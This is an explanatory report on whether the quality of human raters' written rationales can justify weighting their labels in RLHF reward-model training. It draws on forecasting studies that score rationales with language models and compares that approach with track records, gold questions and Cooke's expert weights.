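# Weighting human feedback by the quality of raters' stated reasons

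## Labels, written reasons and weights

Companies that build AI chatbots pay raters, also called annotators or labelers, to judge the chatbots' answers. Raters may give a preference label, which records the better of two answers, or a safety label, which records whether a single answer is harmful. Developers train their systems on these labels and later test the systems against more of them. In some projects, raters also write a rationale, a sentence or two explaining their judgement.

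Raters often disagree, and some presumably judge better than others, but the standard training procedure gives every label equal weight. If the quality of raters' written reasons indicated which raters or labels were more likely to be right, developers could give those more weight. Whether it does is an open question, and much of the evidence comes from outside AI, from forecasting tournaments, political psychology and crowdsourcing research.

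### How a label trains a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI tuned its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, InstructGPT produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT towards higher scores. All those scores depended on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, so a mistake that many raters shared could spread to answers no rater saw. When several raters label the same item,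 developers combine their labels into one before training the reward model, for instance by majority vote, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026).

The mathematics comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is its share of their combined strength. Write each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, and the chance depends only on the difference between the scores. With $r_w$ for the answer the rater preferred and $r_l$ for the other,

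$$P(\text{preferred answer wins}) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. The size of one label's effect on the scores is $1-\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which is 0.12 when the preferred answer already leads by 2 points and 0.88 when it trails by 2. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by 2 points, a mistaken label therefore has about seven times the effect of a correct one, which is a large part of the reason for weighting labels.

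### Unequal weights

To give labels unequal influence, developers multiply each loss by a weight before adding up:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i.$$

When every $w_i$ equals 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 2 has the same effect as entering the label twice, and a weight of 0 removes the label.

The choice of weights can greatly affect how well a reward model performs. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 155,577 preference labels from users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They then tested the models on science, mathematics and coding comparisons labelled by qualified raters or automatic checkers. With equal weights the average loss was 0.6631, slightly better than the 0.693 of a model that always gives even odds. With learned weights it fell to 0.5572. Driss and colleagues computed how a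 small change in each label's weight would alter the finished model's loss on a small trusted dataset, and adjusted the weights accordingly, without using any written reasons. Some of the gain presumably came from picking out labels on relevant subjects, so the result shows that weighting can help, but not that careful raters received higher weights.

A rater-level weight is one number applied to everything a person submits. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write the weighted loss as the sum over raters of each rater's reliability times the loss on that rater's labels. They propose measuring reliability by whether people give the same verdict when an item is repeated later or reworded. In a dataset of harm ratings, they found that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They say it is still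 unknown whether such weighting yields a better reward model.

A label-level weight belongs to a single judgement, so the same rater can count heavily on one item and lightly on the next. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, attach to each comparison a reliability between 0 and 1. They do this within a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. If $p$ is the chance that the true preference runs the way the rater reported, the probability of the observed label becomes

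$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary model. At $w = 1/2$ the label carries no information, and at $w = 0$ the method reverses the label rather than dropping it from the sum.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any test can tell from a single label whether it is faithful or reversed. Suppose the two are equally likely and the analyst knows the true gap $d$ between the two answers' scores. The best possible test still errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, or 27% for a gap of one point. Their method gets extra evidence from how strongly each label conflicts with the fitted model's predictions. A written rationale would be another source of such evidence, and it comes with the label.

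A rater-level weight can be fairly steady because it can draw on hundreds of judgements, but it counts a nurse's verdicts on drug doses and on poems equally. A label-level weight can vary from item to item, but it may have to be based on a two-sentence explanation.

### Two raters and a medical answer

In an invented example, a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot replies that a standard dose for a day or two is fine for most people, and that the user should see a doctor if the headache persists.

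Rater A labels the answer safe and writes: "It keeps to a standard dose for a day or two, which is low risk for most people. It also tells the user when to see a doctor."

Rater B labels the answer harmful and writes, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with some blood pressure tablets it can strain the kidneys. The answer doesn't include a question about which tablets the user takes."

Neither rater has written anything false. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the answer is safe. A safety label needs only one answer, so the loss is $-\log p$ for A's label and $-\log(1-p)$ for B's, and the weighted total is

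$$L = -w_A \log p - w_B \log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point at $p = w_A/(w_A+w_B)$. With equal weights, the model predicts 0.5. If someone scores the rationales and gives B a weight of 3 against A's 1 for naming a mechanism and a missing question, the prediction falls to 0.25, and training steers the chatbot away from answers of this kind. A scorer who preferred A's attention to dose and follow-up could as easily move the prediction to 0.75, though the labels are identical in all three cases. A real model learns from many items at once, so its predictions would only be close to these figures.

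The effect of the weights also depends on where the developer applies them. The loss above preserves A's dissent as a probability. If the developer instead takes a weighted vote first and trains on the winner, B's verdict becomes the only label, whether B's weight is 1.01 or 3.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues had three to five raters judge each pair and justify their choice in one or two sentences, 10 to 50 words in all. The researchers then chose the three labels that agreed best and averaged them, without using the justifications. In the previous release, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), 90.1% of justifications touched on matters close to helpfulness and 5.9% mentioned style. NVIDIA had told its raters to concentrate on substance, so the low figure for style may partly reflect what they thought they should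 mention.

### Measuring accuracy

To find out whether good reasons go with good judgement, one needs a measure of good judgement. Forecasting has one. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a ceasefire by June, the Brier score is the squared gap between 0.8 and the outcome, counted as 1 if the ceasefire comes and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2.$$

The score is 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because some questions are easier than others, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each forecast with the median of the eleven most recent forecasts by other people on the same question. It rates each person by averaging their normalised scores over a season.

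No later event shows whether a rater labeled the ibuprofen answer correctly. Nobody checks what happens to the user, and we could infer little about the next thousand people to get the same advice from one user who took the tablets without trouble. OpenAI at first asked contractors whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because, according to Ouyang and colleagues, it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Preference labels are also hard to check when the two answers are close. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found the lack of an unambiguous right answer especially troublesome in such cases. Researchers instead use gold questions, whose answers they believe they know, or measure how often raters agree with the researchers' own labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the second method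 and reports that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement from 72% to 77%. Such figures measure accuracy only as far as the researchers are right, and people dispute whether some labels have a right answer.

Most of the evidence on reasons and accuracy is reported as a correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score rationales for sixty reasoning patterns and combined the scores into one number. That number correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at .51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. Squaring $r$ gives the share of variation in one quantity that a linear prediction from the other accounts for, which is about 4% and 26% here.

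If rationale scores and accuracy both follow bell curves, the better-scored of two randomly drawn rationales goes with the more accurate forecast with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. This comes to 56% for single forecasts and 67% when the comparison is between forecasters. The second figure is higher at least partly because averaging over a season cancels much of the luck in single outcomes. An $r$ of .19 could therefore be useful across thousands of labels and still be a poor reason to overrule Rater A on one. Lower Brier scores are better, so Karvetski and colleagues reversed the scale to make a positive $r$ mean that better reasons go with better forecasts. The correlation doesn't establish a cause, since people who spend longer on a question may both write more carefully and forecast better.

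### Where the question comes from

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a list of open problems under its Alignment Project. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda asks whether alignment would improve if developers weighted training signals by the confidence raters express. The weights could apply to labels, so that a rater's hesitant choices count for less, or to raters, so that people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy count for less. The agenda assumes that every output has a quality someone could in theory know, so it does not address the difficulty with the ibuprofen answer.

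AISI credits the idea to Irving and Askell (2019), whose *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argued that training AI on human judgement raises questions about people that only experiments on people can answer. Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner. They suspected that debate would work with strong judges but magnify the errors of weak ones. Forecasting research had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who outperformed their peers for years, and Irving and Askell hoped to find similarly skilled "superjudges". They wanted a way to pick out good judges without an independent source of correct answers, but granted that researchers would need such a source to test whether the filter works. A score for rationales would be a filter of this kind. Researchers could test it on forecasts, whose outcomes become known, and then apply it to labels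 that can't be checked this way. That plan depends on judging ability carrying over from one domain to another, which Irving and Askell listed as a separate unknown.

Weighting by reasons can separate raters whom weighting by confidence cannot. If raters A and B disagree and are each 90% sure, confidence weights leave the model at 0.5, but their rationales might still differ in quality. A person or a language model has to score those rationales, however, and can get that wrong. Confidence weighting has already been used without human raters. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model supplies both the preference labels and the confidence that weights them. Choosing people by their reasons has a longer history in crowdsourcing, where one proposal was to select workers whose written justifications were more complex than the median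 worker's. *Cicero* (2018), which describes a system in which crowd workers argue over their answers, tested that measure after improving worker training and found no significant correlation with workers' initial accuracy on the task it examined.

By 2022, AI laboratories were also using writing to choose raters. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI checked how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, looking for about 6 out of 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively. The screen did not obviously increase agreement among raters, since the chosen raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group hired without it.

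Anthropic relied much more heavily on writing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the AI would also be better judges of its answers. They assessed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. They did not filter workers by agreement, and every comparison in the dataset had equal weight. They later found that researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of labels, which they called poor; chance would give 50%. This figure covers the workers as one group, so we cannot tell from it whether the better writers were the better judges. The writing they assessed was also what workers wrote to the AI, and the interface did not ask workers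 to explain their choices.

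## The case that written reasons show who judges well

A company knows very little about how well its new raters judge, but if they write a rationale with every label, it has some evidence from the first day. It could instead wait for track records to build up, but that requires trusted answers to some of the items. It could also set tests, but these take time and may measure a different skill from the one the work needs.

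Karvetski and colleagues argue that written rationales are a practical way to identify good forecasters. Past accuracy is the best guide to a forecaster's later accuracy, but newcomers have no track record. Cognitive tests require a separate sitting. Researchers can also look at how often and how far people revise their forecasts, but only if people return to the same question. Rationales require no track record, separate test or return visit, and many organisations already collect them. Karvetski and colleagues paid about $400 for a language model to score 55,463 rationales, less than a cent each.

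The argument also needs a reason to think that good judges write differently from poor ones. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, give an example from a 2019 tournament that asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The first forecaster took what psychologists call the inside view, reasoning only from the case at hand. The second took the outside view, which means finding comparable cases and checking how often the event happened in them. Research on judgement favours the outside view on average, although a shrewd reading of one leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison. If people tend to reason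 the same way from one question to the next, and their writing shows how they reason, a rationale for one judgement is also evidence about how good their other judgements will be.

### Early tests on forecasters' language

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) describe *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* as the first systematic study of language and forecasting ability. They took 55,099 forecasts with written justifications from Good Judgment Open, a public website where people forecast news events. The 2,284 forecasters could choose their own questions, so Zong and colleagues standardised the Brier scores within each question to remove the advantage of choosing easy ones. They then trained classifiers to tell the best forecasters from the worst using only their text.

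The classifiers were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most accurate one, a language model called BERT, reached 77% when separating the top 200 forecasters from the bottom 200, but fell to 65% with the top and bottom 1,000, which is nearly everyone. The 70% figure therefore mostly reflects how well the classifiers tell very good forecasters from very bad ones, and people near the middle are harder to classify.

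The 500 best forecasters wrote about 69 words and punctuation marks per justification, compared with 47 for the 500 worst. They also quoted outside sources more often and used less emotional language. Phrases such as "based on the" and "it seems unlikely" were associated with greater skill, and phrases such as "it will be" and "he will" with less.

One experiment by Zong and colleagues closely resembles the problem of judging a newly hired rater. They trained their models on the full writings of 60% of the forecasters, then ranked a separate test group using only each person's first written justification. Of the 100 people BERT ranked highest, 67 were in the better half of forecasters. When the same people were ranked by the Brier score of that first forecast, 62 of the top 100 were. A gap of five in a hundred could easily be luck, and one Brier score is a weak measure of a forecaster's skill.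 Still, the text was about as informative as the score, and it was available before the outcome was known.

Zong and colleagues also tested whether text can distinguish one person's better judgements from their worse ones, which weighting individual labels would require. They used 16,044 notes in which 19 analysts at a financial research firm forecast companies' earnings per share. They measured each error relative to the same analyst's usual error, so a classifier could not succeed just by recognising the better analysts. They trained on notes from 2014 to 2016 and tested on different companies in 2018. Simple classifiers separated the most accurate notes from the least accurate about 60% of the time, and BERT did so 64% to 71% of the time. Some of this accuracy may reflect differences between companies, because earnings are harder to forecast in some industries, and a classifier could learn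 the vocabulary of those industries without learning anything about reasoning.

In 2022, Karvetski and colleagues trained a classifier to detect one habit, the use of comparison classes, and averaged its results over each person's rationales. The averages correlated with accuracy at .18 among 485 paid crowd workers in the 2019 tournament, and at .32 in a larger tournament from 2011 to 2015. In the last year of the larger tournament, forecasters also ticked a box if they thought they had used a comparison class. The ticks correlated with accuracy at only .15 that year, compared with .33 for the classifier.

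In *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024) collected 1,530 predictions with written rationales, along with the forecasters' psychological traits and other people's evaluations of the rationales. A model trained on these features predicted the accuracy of held-out predictions very well. No question had resolved when people made their forecasts, so the model had no track records to use, as is the case with a newly hired rater.

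It is harder to say how much the reasons contribute. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, reports that the two most useful features were how extreme the probability was and how far it lay from the group's average, neither of which requires any text. Linguistic features of the rationales came next. Martin also points out that the study had 153 participants and 10 questions, and doubts that its results would hold on large forecasting platforms. With only ten outcomes, almost any feature that happened to go with the right answer on three or four of them would look useful.

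### From sixty patterns to one score

The main evidence for this view is the 2026 study by Karvetski and colleagues, which reuses data from the 2011–2015 tournament but analyzes each rationale with a language model instead of word counts. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament, whose questions covered world politics, economics and security.

The archive holds 424,764 rationales, many of them empty. "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues kept the first rationale each person gave on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words, which is within the 10 to 50 words that NVIDIA's raters wrote to justify a preference label.

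The researchers then described sixty reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs). They recorded in advance whether they expected each one to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. *Statistical Reasoning*, for example, covers the use of past cases or data, including comparison classes. *Simplification Bias* means treating a complex situation as a simple one. Other patterns concern sources, emotion, teammates and attention to the question's deadline.

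OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the rationales. It was given the question, the rules for resolving it, the date, the forecast, the rationale and all sixty descriptions. For each pattern it returned 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. For example, on 20 December 2013 one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, because time was running out and Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. A scorer following the descriptions would presumably give this rationale credit for *Timing* and for expressing a level of certainty that matches the 2%. Judging that match requires the probability, so an EQM score depends on the forecast as well as the writing.

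Sixty scores do not make a weight, and someone has to decide how much each pattern should count. Karvetski and colleagues left that to a LASSO regression, a method that predicts one quantity from many others while discarding those that add little. Let $y_i$ be the accuracy of forecast $i$ and $x_{ij}$ its standardised score on pattern $j$. The method chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

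$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

The first part is ordinary prediction error. The second is a penalty on every coefficient, and when $\lambda$ is large enough it pushes many of them to exactly zero. The researchers dropped ten patterns beforehand because they appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Of the other fifty, the regression kept 19 for predicting the accuracy of single forecasts and 20 for predicting the accuracy of forecasters over a season. A rationale's score is the accuracy that the finished formula predicts from it.

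A formula fitted and tested on the same data would look better than it is, so the researchers divided the questions into five groups and scored the rationales in each group using coefficients fitted on the other four. For the season-long analysis, they averaged each person's pattern scores and divided the forecasters' seasons instead of the questions. That is a weaker safeguard, because the forecasters used for fitting and those used for testing must have answered many of the same questions.

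The accuracy of a single forecast is the local crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's own, where the local crowd is the median of recent forecasts by other people. Suppose the crowd says 30% and a forecaster says 10%. If the event does not happen, the forecaster's accuracy is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If it does happen, it is 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32. Events given a well-reasoned 10% will still happen about one time in ten, which limits how well the accuracy of a single forecast can be predicted from its rationale.

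### What the scores predicted

For comparison, Karvetski and colleagues put 122 older text measures through the same procedure. These included counts of words in psychological categories, the comparison-class classifier from 2022 and automated complexity scores. On single forecasts, the older measures correlated with accuracy at .06, compared with .19 for the EQM score. For forecasters over a season, the correlations were .39 for the older measures and .51 for the EQM score.

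On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the older measures would pick the more accurate of two single forecasts 52% of the time, and the EQM score would do so 56% of the time. For two forecasters, the figures are 63% and 67%. The language model's main advantage is therefore in judging single rationales, where counting words was hardly better than chance. Length didn't help there either, as its correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts was below .01.

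The table lists the patterns with the largest coefficients at either level. Each coefficient is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The two columns use different measures of accuracy, so coefficients can be compared only within a column.

| Pattern | What the language model looks for | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
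| Forecast and Rationale Align | Text and probability favour the same outcome, with matching certainty | +.023 | +.046 |
| Timing | Use of the question's deadline or the time left | +.001 | +.032 |
| Teaming Agree | Agreement with a teammate's point | +.003 | +.025 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | An outcome described as inevitable or impossible | +.011 | +.014 |
| Extreme Confidence | A claim that the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | −.019 | 0 |
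| Confirmation Bias | Evidence for a favoured outcome, with no search for evidence against it | −.010 | −.017 |
| Simplification Bias | A complex situation treated as simple | −.005 | −.036 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | Text and probability that conflict | −.005 | −.031 |
| Inside View | No use of past events or precedent | 0 | −.027 |

Most of this is what a textbook on judgement would predict. Individually, 36 patterns correlated clearly with forecasters' accuracy, 34 of them in the direction the researchers had recorded in advance. A model that was picking up coincidences in the data would be unlikely to match those expectations so often.

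Individual coefficients are less reliable. *Extreme Confidence* and *Inevitable or Impossible* have very similar descriptions but opposite signs for single forecasts. The second may identify people who noticed a real obstacle, such as a vote scheduled after the deadline. Regressions also often give opposite signs to two overlapping predictors, in which case neither sign means much by itself.

The coefficient on *Teaming Agree* may reflect the benefits of being on a team. The tournament's organisers put some forecasters in teams and left others to work alone, and Karvetski and colleagues had found in 2022 that team members were clearly more accurate. A forecaster who writes "I agree with Maria" has a team, so the measure partly picks out who was on one. It would not be useful for weighting raters who label alone.

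The choice of scoring model made little difference. When Karvetski and colleagues repeated the exercise with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations were .15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters. The wording of the request mattered much more. When GPT-4o scored a sample of 500 rationales for one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, only 60% of the scores stayed the same. When it scored them for *Forecast and Rationale Misalign* alone, it found clear evidence of that pattern in 497 of the 500. The scores are meaningful only as part of the whole procedure, so a developer could not pick out three or four patterns and expect them to work as before.

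The practical argument for using rationales is that they are informative from the first judgement, but the most impressive result, a correlation of .51, comes from forecasters with at least ten scored rationales in a season. For one rationale and the forecast it accompanies, the correlation is .19. The experiment by Zong and colleagues is better evidence of how much a first rationale reveals about its author. In that experiment, 67 of the 100 top-ranked people were in the better half. A company could use these methods from the first day, but it would learn much more after raters had written several rationales.

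### Poor judges stand out more than excellent ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted individual forecasts into nine equal groups by EQM score. Forecasts in the lowest group were on average 0.13 worse than the local crowd, and those in the third group were 0.04 worse. Performance improved little after that, by 0.01 from the fourth group to the sixth and by 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth.

Forecasters showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The lowest group was 0.19 standard deviations less accurate than average and the third-lowest was 0.05 more accurate, a gain of 0.24 within the bottom third. The gains within the middle and top thirds were 0.12 and 0.08.

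For single judgements, the evidence therefore supports cutting the weight of the worst rationales and leaving the rest about equal. A weight that rose steadily with the score would treat the difference between a good rationale and an excellent one as if it were as informative as the difference between a terrible one and a passable one. Giving Rater B three times Rater A's weight on the ibuprofen answer would be hard to justify, because both wrote relevant and specific reasons and neither looks like a candidate for the bottom third. Rater-level weights could vary more, since accuracy kept rising across the whole range of forecasters.

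### Whether the model already knew the answers

All the tournament's questions had resolved by 2015, and GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023. Those data could well have included the fact that the talks with North Korea did not resume. If so, the model would rate a forecaster who said 2% as sensible and one who said 60% as biased because of the outcome rather than their reasoning. Holding out a fifth of the questions does not prevent this, because it keeps outcomes from influencing the coefficients but not the pattern scores.

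Karvetski and colleagues answered this with new data. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of them work, had run an experiment in which 3,143 people wrote rationales for 24 questions. The questions resolved in the summer of 2025, so GPT-4o's training data could not have included the outcomes. The researchers scored the rationales with the same model and combined the scores using the coefficients from the old tournament, without refitting them.

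Some adjustments were necessary. The new forecasters predicted quantities, and instead of a probability they gave three values: a median, a low value with a 25% chance that the truth would fall below it, and a high value with a 75% chance. Karvetski and colleagues reworded five of the sixty descriptions to suit. They also needed another measure of accuracy. If $q$ is the value a forecaster gave for level $\alpha$ and $x$ is the true value, the penalty is

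$$\alpha\max(x-q,0) + (1-\alpha)\max(q-x,0).$$

Someone whose low value was 100 gets a penalty of 5 points if the truth is 120 and 15 if it is 80, because a low value should be below the truth most of the time. The researchers averaged the three penalties and ranked the forecasts on each question.

The EQM score correlated with accuracy at .16 across 42,809 forecasts and at .46 across 2,221 forecasters, compared with .19 and .51 in the old tournament. Memory may have contributed to the original figures, but it cannot explain the new ones. An overlap of questions between the fitting and test groups cannot explain them either, since all the questions were new. Low scores were again the most informative. Among forecasters, average rank rose by 10 percentage points within the bottom third, 2 within the middle third and 1 within the top third.

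The result also addresses a weakness in the claim that rationales need no track record. An individual forecaster doesn't need one, but fitting the coefficients requires many known outcomes, and developers could not get these for most preference labels. In the 2025 data, coefficients fitted on one group of people worked for different people answering different questions a decade later. It is therefore at least possible to fit coefficients where outcomes are known and use them elsewhere, though so far this has only been done with other forecasting questions.

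### Reasoning or effort

Conscientious people may write fuller explanations and also forecast better, in which case the score would measure effort. The old tournament allows a partial test, because its organisers randomly chose some forecasters to receive training in probability. The course covered comparison classes, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took it with 199 who did not.

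The trained group wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words versus 29.0. Even after accounting for length, they scored higher on five patterns, including *Statistical Reasoning* and *Fact Based*, which match what the course taught. Effort alone would not explain why those five rose. The EQMs seem to reflect how people reason, or at least how they have learned to write about it.

The trained group was no more accurate, however. Its average was 0.12 standard deviations below the norm, and the untrained group's was 0.13 below. With about two hundred people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit, and Karvetski and colleagues did find one of 0.09 standard deviations in their larger 2022 sample. But going by the 2026 figures, a person's rationales can improve on several of the patterns the researchers had linked to accuracy without that person becoming more accurate. This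 may not matter to a company choosing among raters, since a sign of good judgement can be useful without being its cause. It would matter a great deal to a company that hoped to improve its raters by teaching them to write this way.

### Tentative wording and other disputed signs

The studies' findings match on some features of good forecasters' writing and differ on others. The table compares three features across four datasets. Zong and colleagues analysed Good Judgment Open and the earnings notes, and Karvetski and colleagues analysed the two tournaments in 2022.

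| More of this in the text | Good Judgment Open | 2019 tournament | 2011–2015 tournament | Earnings notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative or uncertain wording | More accurate | More accurate (r = .17) | No clear link (r = .03) | Less accurate |
| Focus on the past | More accurate | More accurate (r = .13) | More accurate | More accurate |
| Quotations | More accurate | No clear link | More accurate | Not tested |

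A focus on the past is consistently associated with accurate forecasting, which fits the argument for the outside view. The evidence on tentative wording is mixed. More skilled forecasters on Good Judgment Open used words like "maybe" and "seems" more often, which Zong and colleagues took as support for the idea that good forecasters tolerate ambiguity. But in their own earnings data, the more accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements.

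Their explanation is that the two datasets make different comparisons. The first three columns compare people with each other, while the earnings notes compare each analyst's forecasts with that analyst's other forecasts. Skilled people might hedge more overall but still be right more often when they feel sure. Zong and colleagues checked this by comparing the 19 analysts, and those who hedged more tended to have smaller errors, with a rank correlation of −.24 between hedging and error. With so few people, that correlation could easily arise by chance. If the explanation is right, hedging should raise the weight given to a rater but lower the weight given to an individual label, so the two weights would need different formulas.

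Both tournaments compare people, so the difference between their results still needs explaining. Training may be part of the explanation. Karvetski and colleagues found that training in the 2011–2015 tournament made forecasters more accurate and their language less tentative. Together, those two effects could hide a positive link between hedging and skill. The 2019 crowd workers were not part of that training scheme.

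Word counts also can't distinguish a "might" in a careful estimate from one in idle speculation. A language model should be able to, but the EQM results are mixed too. *Speculative Terms*, which covers words like "could" and "might", had a negative coefficient for both single forecasts and forecasters. *Wallowing in Uncertainty*, in which a forecaster laments that the situation is too complex to forecast accurately, correlated weakly with better forecasting (r = .12), though Karvetski and colleagues had predicted the opposite. A developer who generalised from the Good Judgment Open result and gave hedged judgements more weight would have favoured the less accurate earnings notes.

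## The case for past accuracy and agreement instead

The wording of a rationale is at best indirect evidence of how well a rater judges. A developer could instead measure raters' accuracy by checking their labels against known answers. Where there are no known answers, the developer could check whether raters agree with each other, or whether each rater gives the same label when shown the same item again. On this view, a rationale is worth scoring only if it adds information that those measurements don't provide.

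### Track records against rationales

Karvetski and colleagues compared the two using the 2011–2015 tournament. For each pair of consecutive seasons, they used the first season to measure people's accuracy and to fit the formula for the EQM score, and tested both on the second. The sample included 990 forecasters over three pairs of seasons. Each forecaster had at least five scored questions in the first season and five rationales in the second.

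| Indicator | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy over a season | Correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .70 | .13 |
| Size of revisions (smaller is better) | .57 | .13 |
| EQM score | .55 | .16 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .52 | .09 |
| Older text measures | .43 | .05 |
| Word count | .30 | .03 |

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, choosing by past accuracy would identify the better of two forecasters 75% of the time, compared with 69% for choosing by EQM score. For identifying the better of two single forecasts, the rates are 54% for past accuracy and 55% for the EQM score.

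The comparison gave the rationales an advantage. A forecaster's EQM score averaged their rationales from the same season it was predicting, while the accuracy figure was a year old. For single forecasts, the EQM score used the forecast's own probability and rationale, yet past accuracy did nearly as well without any information about that forecast.

The .70 may be somewhat inflated, though. In both seasons, Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions they had answered, so people who always answer a lot of questions would look stable partly for that reason. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives figures from the same tournament that show how much the correlation depends on when and how accuracy is tested. Accuracy on a random half of each person's questions correlated at .74 with accuracy on the other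 half, but leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons correlated at only .37 and .44.

Few other indicators correlated with accuracy nearly as strongly. The correlation was .27 for tests of numerical and abstract reasoning and .10 for political knowledge. It was almost zero for having an advanced degree (.01) and for people's ratings of their own expertise (.00). In the earlier studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, the correlations for features of rationales were mostly between .1 and .3.

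A record doesn't need to be long to be useful. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament, past performance predicted accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge once 20 questions had resolved. Among the volunteers in the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made was the most informative part of the record at first, and past accuracy became more informative only after about 40 questions. Among the paid workers in the second season, who are more like a company's raters, past accuracy was the most informative part from the start.

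### Gold questions and Cooke's weights

Forecasters build up a record as events happen. A company can create one for its raters by mixing gold questions into their work without marking them as tests. Suppose a rater is right on a share $a$ of them, is equally prone to both kinds of error, and makes mistakes independently of other raters. If the two labels are equally common, the best weight for that rater in a vote is

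$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right half the time gets zero. One 90% rater can therefore outvote five 60% raters but not six.

These weights are only as accurate as the estimate of $a$. A rater who gets 16 of 20 gold questions right has a measured accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%, which corresponds to weights from 0.3 to 2.4. With 80 right out of 100, the interval narrows to 71–87%. If one item in 20 is a gold question, a rater has to label 2,000 items to answer 100 gold questions.

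Roger Cooke's classical method, published in 1991, applies the same idea to experts who estimate quantities. In its usual form, each expert answers test questions with three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The expert's weight combines what Atanasov and Himmelstein call calibration and information. Calibration concerns how often the truth lands in each range. Over 20 questions, about 1 true value should fall below the low value, 9 on each side of the middle, and 1 above the high value. If 5 fall in each range, the expert is far too confident. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert's results would differ from the expected counts by at least that much, here about 0.00014. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Cooke multiplied the two, so nobody can earn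 a large weight with ranges too wide to be useful, and experts below a minimum calibration score get zero.

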